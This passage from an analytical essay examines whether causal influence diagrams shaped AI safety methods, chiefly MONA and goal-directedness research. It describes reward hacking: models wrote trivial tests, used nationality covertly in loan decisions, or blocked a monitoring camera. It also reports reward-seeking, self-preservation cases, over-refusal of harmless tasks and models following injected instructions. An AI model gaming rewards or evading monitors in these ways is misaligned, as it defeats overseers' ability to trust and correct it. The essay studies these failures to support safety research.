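The action still affects later states, but no arrows run from those states back to the two rewards.

By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent taking action a_i has a control incentive on s_i, rᴵ_i and rᴬ_i, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the run. The proof applies the path criterion for an instrumental control incentive. In ordinary training, the long path above runs through every later state and reward, whereas in MONA none of them leads to a utility node.

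The theorem is slightly stronger than this proof supports, because a path in the graph means only that an incentive is possible. For example, an ordinary agent whose later rewards were all constant would have no incentive to control them. The graph does support the half of the theorem that matters for safety, which is that the incentive is absent under MONA.

The paper also explains the incentive informally, but its explanation fits a different concept, value of control. It describes an agent as having an incentive to control X if "the agent could achieve a higher utility by controlling X directly". Everitt and colleagues defined the instrumental control incentive more narrowly, limiting it to variables the agent can influence. For example, any agent would score higher if it could replace a hard coding problem with an easy one, but it has no instrumental control incentive over the problem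 because the user sets it before the agent acts.

The slip does not affect the theorem, because the proof uses the correct criterion. The two concepts also give the same answer at the level of the graph for the variables that the theorem covers. These variables are all downstream of the action, so both concepts depend on whether a path leads from the variable to a utility node. The informal explanation would mislead a reader only about things that the agent cannot affect, such as the original problem.

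A more serious limitation is that the MONA diagram does not show where approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if rᴬ equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA also finds a policy with the highest possible total reward. They present this as evidence that myopic training need not make an agent less capable. But if the reward is flawed, the policy with the highest total may be a reward hack, which MONA would then learn. The diagram would be the same, with no path through later states. Actor-critic systems have the same problem.

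An overseer can score each action by the reward they would expect if they took over afterwards. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will then do at least as well as the overseer. A MONA agent can therefore outperform its overseer, which an agent that perfectly imitated the overseer could not do.

The theorem also treats each action as a separate decision, although the same neural network makes all of them. Training the network to write code that passes its tests could change how it writes tests, and no arrow in the diagram represents that effect. Only an experiment can show whether the effect matters in practice.

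### Writing tests and reviewing loans

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments, each with a multi-step hack that ordinary training could find. This design works for comparing the two methods, but it doesn't show how often such hacks arise elsewhere. Two of the environments had two steps per run and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model Google had already released.

In the coding environment, the model reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests and then writes a solution. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The solution's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The experimenters measure true performance by running the solution on high-quality tests that are not used in training. The dataset contains 1,149 problems, with 649 for training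 and 500 for evaluation.

Gemini already solved such problems well, which left little room to improve. The experimenters therefore told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, so that training could raise its performance from a low starting point. They acknowledge that this subtly affects what the model tries during training.

Ordinary training and MONA both improved the model's code over the first 300 to 400 training steps. After about 500 steps, the model under ordinary training was hacking its reward. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Later, the model under ordinary training settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. Across ten random seeds for each method, ordinary training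 produced higher observed reward, but MONA produced better results on the separate tests.

This experiment is the most direct test of the theorem with a language model. The code's score could reinforce the choice of tests under ordinary training but not under MONA, and this is the path on which the diagrams differ. Both models tried the hack during training, so MONA's success can't be explained merely by its model never finding the hack. The length penalty may have encouraged the hack, since returning the list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

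In the loan environment, the model summarises a synthetic loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises summaries that mention it. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

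Ordinary training exceeded that limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, but a lower observed reward is a sign of the wanted behaviour here, and changing the nationality made no difference. These results held across five random seeds.

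In one follow-up experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned extra reward. The results hardly changed, so the penalty probably did not lead the model to use nationality covertly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

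The other check replaced the model's final decision with one made by an untrained copy. Early in ordinary training, the hack needed little coordination between summary and decision, because it exploited how an untrained model already responds to summaries. Later, the trained model's own decisions scored higher than the copy's, so the two steps now depended on each other. The hack in the loan experiment was therefore close to a single-step hack at first and became clearly multi-step only later in training.

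### The camera gridworld

The third environment is a grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per time step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can use a box to block the camera and then push in both. Ignoring the time penalty, this hack has an observed reward of 2 but a true reward of 0, because the second box counts as −1 in the true reward. The intended behaviour earns 1 on both measures.

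To calculate approval, the experimenters computed the best policy for the true reward and scored each action by how well that policy could continue from there. This simulates an overseer who already knows how to do the task properly. The experimenters could then vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one step (MONA) to the whole run of up to 50 steps (ordinary training).

With accurate approval, the one-step agent did what the designer wanted, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. Adding random noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, and agents then needed a longer horizon to complete the task consistently. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.

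In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started to hack. A designer could in theory use this relationship to choose a safe horizon, but nobody knows in advance how complicated the easiest hack will be.

Another experiment started with a neural network that always hacked and continued training it with MONA. The network unlearned the hack and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as a network trained from scratch. This supports the view that MONA works by changing the agent's incentives, and not only by steering exploration away from the hack, since that would not have helped an agent that already knew the hack. However, the experiment consisted of three runs in a very small world.

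### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of approval that seems reasonable but makes the method fail. In the loan environment, they had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as approval of the summary. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it could still influence the frozen model. Its decisions again came to depend on nationality.

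Adding the frozen model's decision to the diagram explains the result. The action affects the summary, which affects that decision, which determines the approval. This creates a directed path from the action through a simulated outcome to the reward, so the graph admits an incentive to control the outcome. The original MONA diagram has a single node for approval, so it does not distinguish this design from the safe one.

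The paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to consider how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help them do so. This is restrictive, because an overseer might recognise a good plan without being able to carry it out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful an action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.

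Delegating that prediction to a more capable forecaster reintroduces some of the danger. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary reveals nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer why. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer runs the whole task in the real environment and uses the resulting reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues leave finding the best compromise in realistic settings to future work.

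### Limits and costs

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the coding environment, a model could pass its own tests by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Flattering a user in a single reply is another example. The theorem predicts this limitation, because the agent still has an incentive to control its own approval, which it might do by misleading the overseer.

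How much MONA prevents depends on what counts as a step. If a step lasts a whole week, an agent could cause serious harm within it, and the overseer would have to judge the week's work as a unit. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but they make the agent depend more on the overseer's foresight. For a very capable agent, the longest safe step might be quite short, and Farquhar and colleagues don't give a method for calculating it.

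Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. A myopic agent might take the first step of a hack because that step earns immediate reward, and then discover the rest. A model can also keep habits from earlier training that its current reward does not encourage. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of myopic training, which pointed out that a trained model might learn to optimise for goals of its own.

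A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In a small example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes one worth −91. Only optimising over the entire run ensures the highest total. Because of such cases, there is no simple proof that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks, although an agent is much less likely to find a hack by accident than by optimising for it.

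MONA's main drawback is lost performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' first impression would have disapproved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In Go this loss would bring no safety benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is flawed, a surprising, high-scoring strategy might be a discovery or a hack, and MONA keeps the agent from learning either.

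Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They expected that developers could detect most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking caused serious harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot accept even a few disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to find them. Training against a weak monitor can select for behaviour that evades it, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

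This advice is hard to apply. If a developer can see multi-step hacks, it can often penalise them directly and keep the benefits of ordinary training. Otherwise, it has little evidence that preventing them is worth a less capable model. The case for MONA is therefore strongest when a developer has independent reasons to expect hidden hacks, and the experiments do not give such reasons for real tasks.

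### Later tests

A later version of the paper adds an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected the agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices under ordinary training, and expected MONA to prevent this. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating but did not settle on any, and ended up bidding competitively, as they did under MONA. Since the agents never learned to take turns under ordinary training, the experiment could not show whether MONA would have prevented it. The researchers suspect that the training setup was at fault, because the runs were long and two agents were learning at once.

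Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independently examined the gridworld using the code and data that Google DeepMind had released. In that data, ordinary training ends with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ends with hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast but is not a full replication, because the numbers come from Google DeepMind's own runs.

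Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between these probabilities served as approval. In the best run with a calibrated classifier, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

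That result is hard to interpret because the agent had very little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack it. Heath attributes the low score to insufficient training and describes the experiments as pilots. The classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise a hack. It is still unclear whether a learned overseer can guide an agent well without bringing back the incentive to hack.

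The language-model experiments are harder to check. Farquhar and colleagues published prompts, dataset details and sample outputs, but could not share proprietary parts of their reinforcement learning procedure. Outsiders can test the same idea on other models but cannot repeat the original training exactly.

### Whether the diagrams produced the method

The central idea of MONA predates the use of causal influence diagrams in AI safety. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action that an overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing a goal of their own. The overseer's rating takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent does not have to. Uesato and colleagues built on this proposal in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as conceptually similar to their own approval reward, which they defined more formally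 and tested.

The paper's structure and acknowledgements also suggest that the diagrams came later. The paper introduces myopic training, approval and the combined objective without a graph, then uses the diagrams to formalise an argument it has already made in words. The acknowledgements thank Everitt for conversations about "applying the causal incentive diagram framework to our work", which implies that the work had already begun. They also thank Uesato for conversations about supervising a model's process and for early ideas about the coding environment.

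Some evidence suggests that the diagrams played a larger role. Farquhar led the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, which derived a training method from a diagram, so he knew this way of thinking before MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives* is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. These connections make some influence plausible, but they do not show that the researchers got the method from a diagram or changed its design because of one.

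The diagrams made the safety claim more precise by separating the incentive that MONA removes, to control later states and rewards, from the one it leaves, to control the approval itself. But the team could have run all three main experiments without the diagrams, and the published diagram does not show the danger of basing approval on outcomes. The diagrams helped to state and explain a method that researchers had reached in another way, so MONA does not meet the standard of a traceable step from diagram to design.

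## Whether language models pursue goals as the diagrams assume

The incentive theorems describe agents with optimal policies. Training a language model adjusts its parameters in small steps and stops short of the optimum. The resulting network is fixed and will meet situations its developer never scored. A diagram of the training task shows which policy would score highest in that task. Anyone who uses it to predict how the finished model will behave has to assume that training found that policy, and that the model will act for the same reasons in other situations.

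### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Since 2022, alignment researchers have debated the objection that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* summarises it, reward "chisels" context-dependent patterns of thinking into a model, and the model need not pursue reward.

Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it drops rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button changes its own future behaviour, but if its goal is to clear rubbish, it has no reason to press the button, since doing so would reinforce button-pressing and make it worse at clearing rubbish. A diagram of the training task contains the path action → button → reward, and an optimal policy would press the button, but the trained robot might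 never do so.

Proofs that reinforcement learning reaches an optimal policy don't settle the question, because they assume the algorithm keeps trying every action. A robot that never touches the button never receives the reward that would reinforce touching it. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't settle the question either, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours a liking for red objects just as much.

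Much of this objection doesn't apply to the theorems, which identify the policies that score best without claiming that the agent thinks about its score. In the MONA experiments, ordinary training taught a model to write easy tests for its own code because easy tests had earned reward, regardless of the model's goals. The objection has more force against predictions of reward tampering, since the model may never try the first step, and less against agents that plan by searching for the highest-scoring action, as Everitt and Hutter's do.

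Language models also weaken the original argument's premise that a learner knows nothing about reward when reinforcement learning starts, and so has no thoughts about reward for that training to strengthen. By then, language models have already been trained on text about reward, graders and unit tests.

### Several goals that fit the same training

A policy that is optimal in training can still pursue the wrong goal outside it, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a simple case, an agent was trained on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right, and when the coin was moved, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. A diagram with the coin as the utility and one with the end of the level as the utility predicted the same behaviour on the training levels, so longer training on them would not have shown which diagram was right.

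*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends the point to language models with a causal graph of how a pattern of thinking gains influence over the deployed model. In its example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A model can do well in this training because it wants reward, because it wants something else and earns reward to keep its influence, or because it has a jumble of narrower motives. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that models behaving almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motives. It adds that the graph omits how a model's reflection might change its motives.

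Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking should be taken seriously among these candidates because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning about means. It also argues that related motives share these advantages. An influence diagram of the training task has only one set of utility nodes, so it can't be used to determine which of these motives a model has.

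### Whether more training closes the gap

The diagrams' developers defend assuming optimality on the grounds that it is a limit more capable systems approach. If they are right, further reinforcement learning should make a model pursue reward more often when doing so conflicts with its developer's wishes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained models on synthetic documents that changed the models' beliefs about what a grader rewards, so that the grader's supposed preference clashed with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the models did what each party preferred. The tendency to side with the grader trended upward throughout reinforcement learning. The average shift towards the grader was 33% in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI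 model, and 86% in a version the team had trained to hack its reward.

The upward trend is good evidence for the developers' reply. The jump to 86% is weaker evidence, because it comes from a model deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards. Both results also depend on documents that made the grader's preference explicit, which ordinary training may not do.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models that reason about how someone is grading or overseeing them. According to OpenAI, such reasoning increased during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models, including in games and capability tests. It was rare in ordinary use. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent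 and 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The commenter suspects that both figures are undercounts. A model can also think about a grader without acting to please it.

Other results count against the reply. Çağatan and Zhao continued training language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in their text gridworlds. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before encountering the safe policy. Larger models did the same, and neither prompts to explore nor finer-grained credit for each action solved the problem. In a task about accepting interruption, models that appeared safe had misunderstood the environment, so a diagram could have predicted their behaviour correctly for the wrong reason.

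More training therefore helps when the model explores widely and learns the goal shown in the developer's diagram, but more training alone doesn't ensure either condition.

### Finding agents by changing their world

Analysts usually assume which node in a diagram is the decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), four of whose six authors were at DeepMind, proposed finding it by experiment instead. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

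Their example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. On the ice it goes where it intended 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

against 0.3 for choosing left. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the numbers swap and the mouse should switch to left. It should also switch if the ice makes it slip 75% of the time.

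Kenton and colleagues record such results by adding a second layer to the graph. Each variable gets a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that sets the variable, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's mechanism means that a change in where the cheese tends to be would change how the mouse decides.

Further interventions distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to the cheese. If the experimenter instead cuts off everything that the cheese affects, the mouse still responds to changes in how it gets cheese, which marks the cheese as the utility. The mouse's response must also disappear when its choice no longer affects anything.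 An algorithm applies these tests to every pair of variables and returns a diagram with decisions and utilities labelled.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent plays optimally after every intervention. The method can therefore find the decision node, but only by assuming the rationality in dispute. The experimenter must also be able to change each mechanism at will and let the agent learn of the change.

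Under the definition, a reinforcement learning training process counts as an agent, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy generally does not count, because it no longer adapts once training stops. The incentive theorems therefore fit the training process better than the model it produces.

That distinction is less clear for a language model, because a prompt can tell it that the consequences of its actions have changed. Similarly, the synthetic documents in the reward-seeking study change what a trained model believes about its grader, and the experimenters check whether its behaviour changes too. This resembles moving the cheese, but Kenton and colleagues' full test would also require cutting off the grader's downstream effects, to check whether the model wants approval for its own sake.

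### What a capable agent has to know

The causal definitions of intention and deception refer to an agent's own model of the world, so they apply only to systems that have one. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt, both then at Google DeepMind, prove that certain capable agents must have such a model. They show that if an agent still chooses well after someone interferes with the variables in its environment, an observer could reconstruct the environment's causal graph and probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

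The reconstruction looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor earns 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter announces that each patient will be infected deliberately with probability m. If the doctor knows that a fraction p of patients are sick anyway, treatment becomes the better choice once

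m + (1 − m)p > 0.5.

If the doctor switches at m = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. Combining many such interventions reveals how the hidden variables affect one another. When the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The 2024 theorem holds for almost all diagrams of one kind, which excludes tasks where the decision affects the utility by changing the environment. Every control incentive on something other than the utility itself involves such a change. The theorem therefore covers a system that classifies scans but not a recommender that alters its users' opinions. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes the extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

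The successor, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, does let actions change the environment. All four authors were at Google DeepMind. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

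√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. The observer gets the estimate by setting goals that can be met in either of two ways. For example, if a repair robot may either fix a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice shows which plan is more likely to work.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

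An agent that is good only at goals it can reach in one step is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities. MONA's myopic training doesn't put a language model in this position, because the model has already learned about the world before that training starts. The main theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and it shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

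In both theorems, the observer knows the agent's goal and works out its world model. Neither theorem identifies the goal, so a language model could satisfy either one while pursuing something other than its training reward.

### Measuring how hard a system pursues a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer of *Discovering Agents* with a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a system's actions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given utility. To allow for imperfect agents, they find the most random policy that reaches each level of success, then use the policy that best fits the system's actions.

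In their example, a mouse sees whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same. That policy gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. A system scores 0 for any utility it cannot affect.

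When the utility is unknown, as with a recommender suspected of steering its users toward some outcome, the measure can be applied by searching a class of possible utilities. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, it depends only on what the system does in the situation as modelled, so a fixed reflex that happens to fetch the cheese every time would score as high as careful planning.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They asked how much of its ability a model puts into a task:

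goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

If random towers average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is 2/3. To estimate the score a model would get by fully using its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated a model that applied all of them.

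The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks. Measurements of a block's height were noisy, and the models knew that repeating them would help.

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | No model clearly reached 1 |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models reached 1 |
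| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high, though neither did the task perfectly |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | No model clearly reached 1 |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before continuing. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait.

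These models are now well behind the frontier, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. The study also scored models on the goal in the prompt, not on the training reward that the incentive theorems concern. A model trained to give short, quick answers might measure each block only once because it is pursuing its training reward well.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

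Arghal and colleagues did not draw an influence diagram, but one is easy to construct. With the door, the diagram has a path from the model's moves through the key to the goal. Without the door, that path is missing, so an optimal agent would never go out of its way for the key. The diagram correctly predicts the large difference between the two cases, but it doesn't predict the model's tendency to collect keys even without the door, which the model may have acquired in its earlier training.

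The team also trained probes to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such methods can help distinguish a model that misjudges its situation from one that isn't trying.

### A language model that draws its own diagram

In the work so far, an analyst draws the diagram to understand a system. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had the system draw the diagram instead. All five authors were at KAIST, a university in South Korea.

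Before acting, the model receives its instructions and a list of possible actions. It then builds a diagram with PyCID, a software library written by members of the Causal Incentives Working Group and others, and labels each utility node as either helpfulness or safety. A function checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The program then adds the diagram to the prompt as text, with an instruction to find the current step in the diagram and reason about consequences. After each action, the model may revise the diagram.

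In one task, the user asked a phone assistant to share the latest text message, which contained a verification code. GPT-4o with an ordinary safety prompt noted that it should not share sensitive information and then shared the message. When given a diagram with a "Privacy Violation" node, it asked the user for consent.

On MobileSafetyBench, a set of phone tasks, GPT-4o refused 80% of the risky ones with this method, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. On AgentHarm, which contains openly harmful requests, the gain was 13 points. RedCode-Exec tests whether a model will run harmful code:

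| Model | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, with diagram | Successful attacks, safety prompt | Successful attacks, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also made some models ask for consent before reading text messages in harmless tasks, which lowered their completion rates by up to 14%. In ten tasks where a message on the phone contained hostile instructions, GPT-4o resisted the instructions in seven tasks with the diagram and one without it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted them in only one task with the diagram. Gemini and Qwen sometimes copied the hostile instructions into the diagram as new nodes.

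Revising the diagram accounted for much of the benefit on the phone tasks. Without revision, GPT-4o's refusals fell from 80% to 37%, because many risks appeared only once it had opened a message. It is unclear how much the graph itself contributes, because none of the comparison prompts had the model write and update an equally long list of risks in plain prose, which might have worked as well. The procedure uses the diagram to structure a model's thinking about harm and never applies the incentive criteria, so its success is not evidence that models pursue their reward as the theorems assume.

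### What a successful prediction would look like

In a convincing test, an analyst would draw a diagram of a frontier model's training before seeing the results. The analyst would pick a variable, such as the user's opinion or the contents of a test file, and describe two versions of the training, only one of which has a path from the model's actions through that variable to the reward. The analyst would then predict that the model learns to exploit the variable only in the version with the path. Because a path merely permits an incentive, the analyst would need numbers to predict that the behaviour appears. The prediction would be most informative where people without the diagram expected something else.

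None of these three studies made an advance prediction about a frontier model, though a developer could have made one internally without publishing it. Langlois and Everitt came close, but with small agents, whose behaviour matched the diagrams in every run. MONA's coding experiment compared the right pair of training methods in a real language model, but the model was small and the diagrams were not drawn first. Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 but interpreted its answers after the fact.

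Watching a finished model cannot fully replace such a test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent guided by a world model will act in an environment where nobody has observed it, and these bounds limit any prediction based on behaviour alone. Training a frontier model twice would be expensive, but researchers could approximate the test more cheaply by using synthetic documents to give one copy of a model the belief that the grader reads a certain file and another copy the belief that it doesn't. They could then check whether only the first copy edits the file.

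## What Google DeepMind's training and release decisions show

A developer's researchers can publish a method that none of its product teams ever uses, so finding out whether incentive analysis affected Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, requires looking at how the company trained and released those models and the reasons it gave. The best starting point is *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which reviews two years of safety work. Shah and Farquhar belong to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on existential risk from AI. Farquhar also led the research on path-specific objectives and MONA, so he would probably know if either had been used in Gemini.

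Until recently, the team preferred conceptual work that might scale to far more capable systems. It avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now expects today's models to resemble the ones that could soon accelerate AI research, and it focuses "more on landing things in production". Most of the influence-diagram papers date from the earlier period. If they did not affect the Gemini models of those years, one reason may be that the team was not trying to change how Google trained those models.

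### What reached production

Shah and Farquhar report practical use of several kinds of work.

| Work | What it does | Use reported |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Read a model's internal activity to detect misuse | Part of Gemini's production safeguards |
| Monitors | Watch the AI agents that Google runs internally | Built into those agents with Google's security teams |
| Risk assessments | Measure dangerous capabilities | Applied to Gemini 3 Pro, among others |
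| Post-training research | Looks for ways to improve a model's alignment after its initial training | Carried out with Gemini teams, with the aim of production use |

Probes, monitors and risk assessments don't change the training reward. The post-training research could change it, but the published projects deal with the examples a model learns from. One project trains models on synthetic documents meant to instil good principles.

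The summary records cases where research changed the team's course. In August 2024 its interpretability work centred on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. The researchers tried them on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Shah and Farquhar also credit the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules linking dangerous capability levels to required safeguards, with getting Google to start work on safeguards well before it needed them. The early start was particularly useful for probes, which touch many parts of Google's infrastructure. There is no similar account of influence diagrams changing a decision.

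One investigation examined a model that had seemed to act to preserve itself, a problem that the diagrams also address. The team studied the model's behaviour and found that ambiguous instructions explained it. A diagram of almost any long task has a path from the agent's actions through its continued operation to its reward, which allows for an incentive to avoid being switched off. The diagram could therefore have shown that a self-preservation motive was possible, but not that this model lacked one.

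### MONA and the causal research

The summary places MONA under "amplified oversight", research on helping weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives. Most of that work is on debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer so that a judge can assess it more easily. Shah and Farquhar describe MONA as an alternative strategy the team explored. They justify it by the incentives it creates, which discourage multi-step reward hacks but not long plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

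MONA's diagrams formalise this argument, but the summary makes it without them and does not mention any use of MONA on a Gemini model. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) also presented MONA as research in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, and emphasised a different benefit, that long-term planning by AI systems would remain understandable to humans. MONA's developers had advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, so the lack of any reported use does not mean that Google tried it on a production model and rejected it. The published evidence shows that MONA has been tested and has an incentive argument behind it, but does not show that it was used in a released model.

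The summary's section on causal research, "Causal Alignment", is about agency. It covers the proof that generally capable agents must learn world models, and the tests of goal-directedness in language models. The team hopes to develop these into a theory of what an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs and goals, and then into practical tools. Neither project uses a diagram to find the incentives in a training setup. The summary leaves out the June 2026 paper on eliciting latent knowledge, which does use diagrams and whose authors include Everitt and Richens. Since the team still only hopes to build practical tools, this research does not point to any training or release decision that it may have changed.

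### The rule against penalising written reasoning

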